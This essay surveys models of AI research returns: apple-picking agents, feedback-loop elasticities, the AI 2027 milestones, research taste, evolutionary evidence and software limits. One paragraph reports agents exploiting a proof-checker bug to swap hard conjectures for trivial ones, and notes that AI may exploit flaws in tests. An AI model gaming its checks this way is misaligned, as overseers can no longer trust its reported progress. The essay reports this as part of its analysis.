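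This conclusion depends on Tadepalli's assumption that when AI becomes better than the best researchers at choosing research directions, it only becomes more efficient at that task. The model can therefore describe AI catching up with people task by task, but it is little help in predicting what superhuman research taste would do.

### Improvements within an agent's reach

Tadepalli also assumes, as Jones did, that a single number describes the state of AI technology. But two laboratories with equally efficient software could have very different opportunities left, if one had made all the easy improvements and the other a few deep ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) account for this difference in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Their model is about AI agents, systems that carry out long pieces of work on their own.

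Cunningham and Shetty compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while agents pick quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. They had noticed many reports of agents improving well-studied algorithms and then running out of useful ideas.

Let h be the share of apples within an agent's reach, x and y the amounts spent on people and agents, and u and v the rates at which each finds apples. Then

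apples remaining = h e^(−ux−vy) + (1−h) e^(−ux)

The first term is the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The second is the high apples, which only people pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples, people find apples at a rate of 0.1 per unit of spending, and agents find them at 0.5. The table shows the share of apples remaining when a laboratory spends everything on people or everything on agents.

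| Units spent | People only | Agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 62% |
| 5 | 61% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 40% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them after about nine units. No amount of spending on agents alone gets below 40 per cent.

The laboratory does best if it spends on agents until another unit would achieve as much if spent on people. In this example, it should switch to people after 3.6 units, when half the apples remain. If it then spends 6.4 units on people, 26 per cent of the apples remain, far fewer than if it had spent all ten units on either alone. The agents give progress a one-off boost, after which each unit spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as before.

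When a stronger model arrives, progress jumps again. If the model's reach is 80 per cent, it can gain up to 16 of the remaining 26 percentage points before progress stalls again. Cunningham and Shetty describe this as a sort of punctuated equilibrium, with a burst of progress for each generation of models.

In this model, a constant elasticity describes human research well but agents' research badly. Cunningham and Shetty convert apples into Jones's level of technology, A, using A = [ln(1/share remaining)]^(1/β). When β is 1, doubling spending on people doubles A from any starting level. For the agents in the example, 1 per cent more spending raises A by 0.75 per cent after two units, 0.34 per cent after five and 0.06 per cent after ten.

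This is awkward for forecasts that convert better software into a larger number of AI researchers. An agent may achieve as much as a person does in a week, but running it twice does not produce two weeks of progress, because both runs find mostly the same apples. Extra copies help only while there is something left within their reach. (The model assumes that people and agents search at random, and Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how much it would change if they could direct their search.)

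### Why the steps may not show

Cunningham and Shetty expect progress as a whole to look smooth anyway. Laboratories release new models often and keep improving the software around them, so the bursts overlap. Human discoveries can also create new work for agents, an effect the equation leaves out. For example, when a person invents a new training method, agents can tune its dozens of settings. AI also helps people with their own research, in addition to working alone.

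These are good reasons to expect a smooth historical record, but they do not show that agents' returns are constant. If each model stalls and progress continues only because a better one replaces it, the long-run pace depends on where the better models come from. So far they have come partly from rapid growth in training compute and from human research. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed and agents would have to make most of the improvements.

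A similar limit applies when agents depend on human discoveries for their work. Suppose every ten human discoveries let agents make five more. Total progress is then 50 per cent faster and looks smooth, but it speeds up further only if people make discoveries faster.

The stalls may also be a poor guide to what happens once people are no longer needed. A forum commentary on the model, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, argues that experiments over the next year or two will probably involve AI that cannot do all of AI research. On this view, such agents would show diminishing returns even if a system that could do all of it would set off an explosion, so today's experiments measure the wrong part of the returns curve. This is a fair reason not to extrapolate from the stalls, but it applies equally to the bursts.

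### When agents can raise their own reach

In the basic model, the agents' reach is fixed. Cunningham and Shetty also consider agents that work on AI research itself, so the apples they pick extend the next generation's reach. They assume that each generation picks every apple it can reach, and that the next generation's reach depends on the total picked so far.

Suppose a small gain in reach gives agents access to some new apples. Their number is the gain multiplied by the density of apples at that height. Picking them raises the next generation's reach by a further amount, b, per apple. Improvement without human help therefore sustains itself if

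density of apples × b > 1

The left side is k, the number from the theory of nuclear chain reactions, with intelligence measured by reach. But this k depends on the agents' position on the tree. If the lower branches are dense and the upper ones sparse, improvement takes off and later fades. If the reverse is true, agents would need people to get them started but could then take off alone.

Human level has no special role in this condition. The density could change well below or well above the highest apples that people can reach. The model gives a reason to expect returns to vary, but not specifically at the point where AI matches people. It is also only a proof of concept, as Cunningham and Shetty say, and nobody has measured how many easy and hard improvements remain in AI research.

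### Multiplying around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared five months later, make fewer assumptions about how AI research works. Their condition adds the direct effect of past discoveries to the product of the elasticities around the feedback loop. If C is AI capability and ε(Y,X) is the elasticity of Y to X, algorithmic efficiency accelerates when

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

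The condition can also take another form, if people, AI researchers and experiments all contribute to a single quantity of research effort, R:

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The usual r is now only the first of three factors. The rule that an explosion requires an r above 1 assumes that the other two multiply to 1, meaning that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. This is reasonable when AI does all the research and every gain in efficiency means more AI researchers, but much less reasonable when AI does only part of the research.

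The middle factor, ε(R,C), measures how much research effort increases when AI gets better, and it is the factor most likely to change on the way to human level. Suppose r is 1.2 and ε(C,A) is 0.5. If ε(R,C) is 0.2, because AI can help only with small jobs, the product is 0.12. If ε(R,C) rises to 2 as AI takes over most of the work, the product is 1.2 and progress accelerates, even though r hasn't changed.

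Cunningham and colleagues note, for example, that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models were of almost no use to researchers. Their rough calibration puts the loop below the threshold for now, though it appears to be getting stronger.

### Growth spurts

A loop that crosses the threshold need not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only the second. If both are necessary and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency A is given by

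1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

As the second algorithm gets cheaper, it accounts for less of the total cost, and improving it further makes less difference. If s is its share of the compute, a one per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by only s per cent. In this case, overall efficiency accelerates only if

direct effect + (loop strength × s) − (1 − s) > 1

The loop strength here is the effect of overall efficiency on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on progress in the second algorithm. The last term accounts for the continuing fall in s.

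For example, suppose the second algorithm uses 90 per cent of the compute at first, the direct effect is 0.5 and the loop strength is 1.2.

| Improvement in the second algorithm | Overall efficiency | Its share of compute | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 90% | 1.48 |
| 3 times | 2.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 47% | 0.54 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 8% | −0.32 |

Progress accelerates at first, then slows once overall efficiency has risen 3.2-fold, far short of the tenfold rise that a perfect second algorithm would allow. The underlying elasticities do not change, so someone who measured the loop during the first stage would find self-sustaining acceleration and could not tell from those elasticities that it was about to end.

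A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. For instance, if the low-level programs that run a model's calculations use 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, better programs can at most double the speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

AI will probably first improve the algorithms whose results are easiest to check. Testing whether a change makes a model cheaper to run takes little time or money, while testing a new architecture can require a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to bring bigger gains in running and prompting models than in designing architectures.

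As with the apple tree, overall progress may be smoother than progress on each algorithm. A modern AI system depends on many algorithms, and AI may begin to improve one as its progress on another runs out. In the example, the first algorithm is a bottleneck only until AI can help with it. If that happens soon enough, the second spurt begins before the first has faded. Two members of the team, writing for METR, say they do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

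A different model leads to a similar pattern. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the extra research productivity from an improvement in AI by the rate at which research is getting harder. If this ratio is above 1, improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink. In the paper's illustrative scenario, capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and the difficulty rate is 2/(1−x). If the extra productivity stays at 3, the ratio falls from 1.5 today to 1 a third of the way to the limit and 0.75 halfway there. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start the process again.

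Burtsev also argues that the threshold need not lie at any particular level of capability. Crossing it depends on how much of an AI's contribution survives testing and ends up in the next model. A laboratory in which people review AI work quickly could cross the threshold before one with more capable AI but slow review. If so, returns may change substantially before AI reaches human level, without changing at human level itself.

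### Narrow and broad capabilities

These models mostly treat capability as one quantity, but AI can be much better at one subject area than another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the loop:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) > 1

C₁ here is narrow capability, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate for a long time while AI's ability to run a business or treat patients improved slowly. For broad capability, C₂, to accelerate too, the left side must still exceed 1 after adding the superelasticity. The superelasticity is the percentage change in ε(C₂,A) when efficiency rises by 1%.

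If the narrow loop gives a total of 1.2, for example, algorithms are accelerating. But if each one per cent rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capability by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capability is 0.9, and its growth slows. This might happen if better algorithms alone were enough to surpass people at optimising code, but other kinds of work also needed data that nobody had collected.

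Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly where answers are easy to check, such as in software, games and mathematics. AI could then be superhuman in those areas and still subhuman in others. A returns curve based on coding and mathematics would keep rising steeply while one based on a wider range of work would flatten, even though the underlying research was the same.

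The implications for self-improvement depend on which of these areas AI research belongs to. Much of it is coding and optimisation, where results are easy to check. But if it also needs research taste, and people remain better at that, human judgement has the same role as the first algorithm in a growth spurt.

However, the distinction between narrow and broad progress may not last. An AI that only optimises algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples, or that keeps learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress, removing an apparent limit on returns.

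## The case that returns rise above human level

Once AI can do every research task as well as people, further improvements make it better than any person. Some forecasters expect these improvements to speed up research more than earlier ones, because a better researcher can make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would make.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why extra copies of an AI may achieve little. A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work make the same discovery twice, and the duplicate is almost worthless. If the ability to divide up research and recombine the results improves too slowly, progress may not accelerate indefinitely, even if AI does all the work.

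Yudkowsky saw a similar pattern in human science, which gains little from more people. A ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. But he mostly blamed human institutions, for example because funders and colleagues can follow only a few leaders. Copies of an AI might avoid these problems, so the poor returns on extra scientists may understate the returns on extra copies.

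### Counting better researchers as more researchers

Davidson and Houlden's model treats a more capable AI as a larger number of AI researchers. One reader objected that their data cover only human-level researchers. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the reader argued, the best AI might make advances each month that no number of people working in parallel could match.

The reader imagined a person who had memorised and understood the entire internet. This person would approach research from a new direction and might easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone else. The rate at which ordinary researchers had been running out of ideas would then be a poor guide to this person's progress in the first year. The same could happen repeatedly, with each new smartest AI finding new easy ideas.

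Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI, not more copies. But the model requires only that each step up in ability speeds up research by the same factor, so it can hold even if a crowd of average researchers cannot replace a genius.

Davidson measured these steps in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely a group is spread. In a normal distribution, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, and one in a thousand is more than 3.1 above. Suppose that raising ability by one standard deviation and tripling the number of researchers each make progress 1.5 times as fast. Raising ability by six standard deviations then makes progress about 11 times as fast, which the model represents as 729 times as many researchers. In reality, that many average researchers might never achieve an 11-fold speed-up, but the model's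 speed-up is still correct if six standard deviations of ability would produce it.

The reply assumes that each standard deviation is worth the same above the best human as below. But if each new smartest AI finds its own easy ideas, a standard deviation should be worth more above human level. Davidson found this argument interesting and suggested testing it with people. Researchers closer to being the best in the world have fewer rivals who could find the same ideas first, so returns to ability should rise towards the very top. Davidson guessed that the test would show this rise.

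Davidson also checked how much the forecast relies on ability. The forecast's median values imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast. A second estimate, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, put the speedup at only 2.2 times. Davidson took this as a sign that the forecast might give ability too much weight. However, the second figure could be too low, because it assumes that some of the gain goes into running more and faster copies.

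Davidson and Houlden doubled their starting estimate of r, which corresponds to the fourfold figure. The 2.2-fold figure would multiply it by only about 1.14. With their other adjustments unchanged, including the final subtraction of 0.5, r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

### Cheaper models and better ones

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated how much AI labour a laboratory gains from better algorithms, counting only cheaper and faster models at first. Suppose an advance doubles what the laboratory can get from its training compute. Greenblatt guessed that the same advance would cut the cost of running a model of existing ability by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Cheaper models are also smaller and so run faster, with speed rising as the cube root of the cost saving. With an exponent of 0.7 on the number of copies and 0.3 on their speed, the total exponent is

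1.25 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3) = 1

Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore doubles the amount of AI labour, even if the AI gets no smarter. A laboratory could do better by spending some of its effort on speed and ability, and Greenblatt raised the exponent to about 1.1 to allow for this. A laboratory that found it hard to cut costs could also work on making its models smarter instead. But the starting value of 1.25 is a guess, and plausible values range from 0.5 to 2, which would put the first result between 0.4 and 1.6.

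Davidson's earlier work gave ability a much larger role. When Davidson counted only efficiency, the estimates of r ran from 1 to 1.6, and the probability of at least a temporary software intelligence explosion was 50 per cent. Including gains in ability raised r to about 3, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 6, and raised the probability to 85 per cent, which Davidson later cut to 65 per cent. When shown this comparison, Greenblatt replied that his own numbers were not very principled and that gains in ability might matter a lot.

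Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, argue that even doubling r to allow for ability is not enough. Researchers usually measure progress by how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland propose also measuring how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match today's system. The second number could be far larger, because old methods may scale badly to new abilities or never reach them. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs.

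This is a strong reason to think that efficiency measures miss something, but it doesn't show how much they miss. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that progress is harder to measure in this direction. The argument also isn't specific to superhuman AI, since old algorithms may have been just as unable to reach abilities well below human level.

### The AI 2027 milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. They marked four milestones in that period. For each, they estimated how much AI would speed up software research and how long people working without AI would need to reach the next milestone with a fixed stock of hardware.

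| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Simulated time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: as good as the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5 times | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25 times | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250 times | 95 years | 0.16 years |
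| Artificial superintelligence: far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | none | none |

The first human-only figure leaves out a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Each later gap would take people about five times as long as the one before, but the speed-up from AI grows fivefold at the second milestone, tenfold at the third and eightfold at the fourth. The last gap would take 95 years at human speed, about four and a half months at 250 times that speed, and two and a half weeks at 2,000 times. In the simulation, the speed-up rises gradually between milestones, and the last gap takes about two months.

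These speed-ups come partly from a survey of eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times from research taste alone. By definition, a superintelligent researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, measured in doublings. Applying the gain from taste twice gives 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10, which raises the speed-up from 25 times to 250.

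The human-only times are also based on the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need about ten years of research to build an AI as good as the median researcher and five more to match the best. Over those five years, cumulative effort would rise by 0.58 doublings while the value of the AI's work rose about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, which gives an r of about 4. If the second step took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3, and the next gap would take people 60 years instead of 19. The forecasters' 80 per cent interval for that gap is 2.3 to 380 years, and for the last gap it is 2.4 to a million years.

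The forecast takes a high value of r from the human range, applies it above human level, and then lowers the final speed-up because r should fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. It therefore does not assume that r rises when AI passes the best human.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think those limits are far away. They see no sign that research taste levels off among the best people, and suggest that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at choosing experiments. They speculate that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone with about ten times the research taste of anyone alive. That requires a few people to be extremely far ahead of the rest. If taste followed the distribution they adopted later, the best of a billion researchers would be only about 3.4 times as good as the best of a thousand. They also argue that human brains are a small sample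 of possible minds, and that designers can change an AI's size, structure and learning methods. This argument does not depend on how human talent is distributed.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced these estimates with the AI Futures Model, which also covers experiments, coding and growth in compute. They expect research taste to drive most of any software intelligence explosion, because once AI does all the coding, a shortage of compute for experiments makes further gains in coding less useful.

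The model measures an AI's research taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises this number by a fixed amount. The value of the AI's choices rises exponentially with the number of standard deviations. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher.

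Taken together, these two assumptions give a constant elasticity. If taste goes up in equal steps as compute is multiplied, and each step multiplies the value of research, then a one per cent rise in effective compute always raises the value by the same percentage. Call that percentage m. With a fixed stock of chips, and with taste T as the only thing that improves, Jones's equation becomes

Ȧ ∝ A^(1−β) × T, where T ∝ A^m

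Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. Lifland's median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. The ratio m/β, which has the same role as r, is therefore about 0.79, and each doubling of the speed of research takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. In the earlier forecast, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI gains taste, based on how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures. Even so, the doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in the earlier forecast.

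However, returns do change within the human range because of how the model combines people and AI. An AI replaces only the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across everyone. The table uses the model's distribution of human taste and assigns the AI's taste to each replaced researcher.

| AI's taste compared with the median researcher | Share of researchers replaced | Rise in the company's taste when AI taste improves by 1% |
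|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 16% | 0.09% |
| equal | 50% | 0.41% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 84% | 0.81% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 98% | 0.97% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 99.9% | 1.00% |

A forecaster who measured returns while AI was slightly worse than the median researcher would therefore underestimate them severely. But the rise is over by the time AI matches the best people, and the percentage stays at 1 from then on. (The exact pattern depends on the averaging. The best people may count for more than their share because they set the direction for everyone else, in which case the rise would come later.)

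The forecasters updated the model in 2026 after seeing early results from a new test of research taste by P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers can be checked. Lifland raised the rate at which AI gains taste from 2.1 to 2.3 and the advantage of top researchers from 3.7 to 4. Together these changes raise m by about 16 per cent, short of the 27 per cent rise that the December median needed to reach the threshold. Kokotajlo used a rate of 3, which would put m above the threshold if the other values stayed the same. The two forecasters use the same equations but disagree about whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate.

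### Nine standard deviations

The least certain step is extending the exponential beyond the people it describes. If three standard deviations multiply the value of research ideas by 3.7, nine would multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50. An early reader of the model had "no idea" whether that was right. No human researcher is anywhere near nine standard deviations above the median, so the estimate can't be checked against a real person.

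The three curves below are the same for everyone up to three standard deviations above the median. Beyond that, each additional three standard deviations are worth half as many doublings as the previous three on the second curve, and twice as many on the third.

| Standard deviations above the median | Constant gains | Gains that halve | Gains that double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 times | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |
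| 6 | 14 times | 7 times | 51 times |
| 9 | 51 times | 10 times | 9,500 times |

If the gains keep halving, the total never exceeds about 14, however far AI gets above human level. In the feedback loop, halving m from Lifland's median would make each doubling take almost three times as long as the one before, while doubling m would make each take about three-quarters as long. A rise in returns of just over a quarter, smaller than the one in the last column, would be enough to turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

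The model's builders replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, which flattens the exponential well above human level. To check the curve within the human range, they surveyed 12 people and compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.01 if the answers described the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they described the best of 100.

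This is close to the test Davidson proposed, and it shows no sign that returns rise towards the top. But it isn't strong evidence against the idea, because the survey recorded the opinions of only 12 people, and the best researcher in a group of 1,000 still has many equals elsewhere who could find the same easy ideas.

Another doubt is that taste becomes less reliable as a field moves into new areas, because researchers learn which experiments are promising from the results of earlier ones. If so, reading every textbook and paper would give an AI a large boost once, but it would have to keep running experiments to maintain its advantage. The strength of this objection depends largely on how well taste learned in one part of a field transfers to the next, which nobody has measured.

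Superhuman taste would also be difficult to recognise. Anthropic built a test of how well models judge AI safety research proposals. It scores the models by their agreement with experienced researchers on cases where the researchers agree with one another. This is a sensible way to compare models with people, but a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. Tests with checkable outcomes avoid this problem, but they leave out research whose value takes years to become clear.

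### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence increased over millions of years of evolution with no sign of sharply diminishing returns. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first or brought far less change. Yudkowsky judged from tools, campfires and throat shapes that intelligence had grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

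Yudkowsky's argument about rising returns starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Natural selection tends to divide energy among organs so that a little more would be equally useful in any of them. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy to other organs. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. Yudkowsky concluded that improvements in how the brain worked had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists know a similar effect from lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

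Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if the mind being improved also did the improving. Natural selection worked from outside at a roughly constant strength, and intelligence still rose steadily. With the same returns, a mind that improved itself would improve faster as it became smarter. He expected any such mind either to get stuck at a low level or to get past it and accelerate.

He recognised several limits to this evidence. A fourfold increase in size is weak evidence about the exact shape of the curve. Selection for intelligence probably also became stronger as early humans relied more on their brains to compete, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from stronger selection rather than higher returns. And only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, which could make the process look easier than it was.

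Others draw the opposite conclusion from human evolution. Human dominance depends almost entirely on intelligence, so selection should have kept increasing it until the returns fell. Human intelligence would then be close to the level where further improvement stops being worthwhile.

The weakness of this argument is that selection responds to the drawbacks of a larger brain as well as the benefits. Suppose every extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain adds 2 per cent to an animal's reproductive success, while the need for more food and the greater danger in birth subtract 0.5 per cent for the first increase, 1 for the second, 1.8 for the third and 3 for the fourth. The brain stops growing after three increases, even though the fourth would bring the same benefit as the others. AI developers pay for chips and electricity, so their costs could start to exceed the benefits at a very different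 level of capability.

Evolution may also have had too little time to redesign the brain, since humans have had language for perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 years. Individuals can benefit from their group's intelligence without having larger brains themselves, which weakens selection for brain size. But Yudkowsky doubted that birth set a hard limit on brain size, since many people with larger than average heads are born safely and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. If size was not tightly limited, it is harder to dismiss the possibility that returns had begun to fall.

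The fossil record stops at human level, so it can show how returns behaved up to that level but not above it. For the range above, Yudkowsky argued from the observation that people are badly designed for much of the work they now do. Most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write software with brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting one another. He saw no reason why building better minds should suddenly become much harder just above the level evolution happened to reach.

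## The case that returns fall above human level

Researchers have proposed several reasons why improvement might suddenly become harder just above human level, though Yudkowsky saw none. Software may approach the limit of what a given computer can do. People may be unable to give AI examples of work better than their own, or to judge such work. Experiments may need more computing power than a fixed stock of chips can supply. The best algorithms may bring gains only in ever larger training runs. Only the shortage of human examples and judgement has to begin at human level, and the other limits could slow progress well below or far above it.

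### The limits of software

No program will ever give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. In their simulations for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that AI software has an "effective limit" and that returns get worse on the way there. Every time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, and it reaches zero exactly at the limit. If r starts at r₀ and the limit is N doublings away, then after n doublings

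r = r₀ (1 − n/N)

Progress accelerates until r falls to 1, then slows. The table applies this rule to a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range.

| r when AI takes over research | Share of the distance covered before progress slows | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | none |
| 1.2 | 17% | about 70 times |
| 2.4 | 58% | about 2.6 million times |
| 3.6 | 72% | about 88 million times |

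With their median r of 1.2, the acceleration ends after only a sixth of the distance.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance by starting with the human brain, which performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. They guess that the first AI able to replace all of a laboratory's researchers will take 10²⁸ operations to train. On that guess, the AI would learn about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They also list reasons why learning could be more efficient than it is in humans.

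| Shortcoming of human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Most of what people experience has nothing to do with their work | 3 to 10 times |
| Teaching material could be much better | 3 to 300 times |
| Brain cells are slow, spread out and able to learn only from their neighbours | 3 to 100 times |
| No one person has all the genetic variants that help | 3 to 10 times |
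| Evolution found a workable learning method, not the best one | 3 to 30 times |
| People have to coordinate through language | 3 to 10 times |

The first row compares the brain with language models, which learn best from about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number in the model. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and, at one data point a second, takes in about a billion data points in 30 years. If the same rule applied to the brain, which it may not, the brain would learn best from two million times as many.

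Multiplying the gains in all the rows gives a total of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10, partly because the same gain may appear in more than one row. They then add the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to catch up with human learning, which gives their range of 6 to 16.

These numbers are mostly guesses, and nobody has observed gains anywhere near as large. The 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude. The comparison is loose, because that figure measures the cost of reproducing an old ability, while the limit concerns how much ability a laboratory can get from a fixed amount of compute.

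Even so, the list supports Yudkowsky's view that evolution did not happen to stop close to the best possible mind. In this model, AI surpasses human learning and continues to improve.

The assumption that r declines steadily is harder to defend. Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or they might stay strong until the last factor of ten before the limit.

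### A proved limit

Mathematicians can sometimes prove exactly where a limit lies, as they now can for matrix multiplication. Most of the computation in running a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2.

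In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI found a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon explained it for other researchers. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. The proof rules out the old conjecture, described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries.

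For grids with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the work to about a third. Lowering it further to 2 would have cut the work by another factor of ten, but the proof rules that out. Further research on the exponent now has zero returns, whoever does it.

In this case returns vanished just above the best human result, but the limit is mathematical and unrelated to human ability. People would have reached a limit of 2.4 themselves, and a limit of 2 would have left AI more room to improve.

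The proof also doesn't limit AI as a whole. The computation needed to run a model is the number of multiplications times the computation each one takes, and the proof applies only to the second factor. A better design that needs a tenth as many multiplications still cuts the computation tenfold. The exponent describes how computation grows for very large grids, so it doesn't determine how fast a particular chip can multiply grids of ordinary size.

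Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of AI progress beyond human level, that proved limits usually apply to exact solutions. For many hard problems, an approximate method gets most of the benefit with a tiny fraction of the computation. For some problems, researchers can learn how good the approximations can be only by finding and running them. If that is true of intelligence, nobody can calculate the effective limit of AI software in advance, and estimates like Davidson and Houlden's will remain guesses until progress stops.

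### Learning from people who know less

While an AI is below human level, a laboratory can improve it with help from people who are better than it. They write the text it learns from, solve problems so that it can copy their solutions, and say which of its answers is best. Once the AI is better than they are, it can learn little from their solutions, and they judge its answers less reliably.

The number of experts needed for a reliable verdict rises quickly as each expert becomes less reliable. Suppose several experts independently judge which of two answers is better. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 97 per cent of the time. Matching that takes nearly 90 experts if each is right only 60 per cent of the time, and about 360 if each is right 55 per cent of the time. If the experts all make the same mistake, adding more does not help.

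This would make returns start to fall at human level, because that is where the judges start to fall behind. The decline would come at different times in different subjects, depending on how good the available experts are and how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one.

Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty the evaluation problem. Self-improvement needs feedback that is fast, detailed and broad enough to measure general intelligence, and nobody knows how to provide it above human level. Without such feedback, progress could stall, or AI systems could get better at exploiting flaws in their tests.

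In one reported experiment, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, which appeared to be solving harder and harder problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

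Human text may also run short. Models are growing faster than the amount of new text worth training on, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply will run out within this decade. The shortage depends on how much data training requires, so it could come before or after AI reaches human level.

Alexander Lerchner, a member of the team, sees a deeper problem in learning from human work, which the study calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn concepts such as force and causality from people who have already worked them out. Lerchner argues that such models may be unable to form new basic concepts from raw observations. To illustrate, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity.

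That seems right, but the obstacle may not be the model. Nobody alive before Newton could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. People reached it through more than two centuries of observation, experiment and new mathematics. So the example may show only that reasoning can't replace evidence. If so, an AI that could run experiments might get past the barrier, but only as fast as the experiments allowed.

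### Data and feedback without people

The usual reply is that AI can make its own training data. Simply training a model on its own output tends to make it level off or get worse. But a model can use extra computing power to try many approaches to each problem and keep the best result. The next model then learns to produce that result directly, so its own attempts start from a higher level. Simulations can also supply data, in amounts that grow with the available computing power.

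This works only if something can identify the best result. Self-generated data therefore turns the data problem into the evaluation problem.

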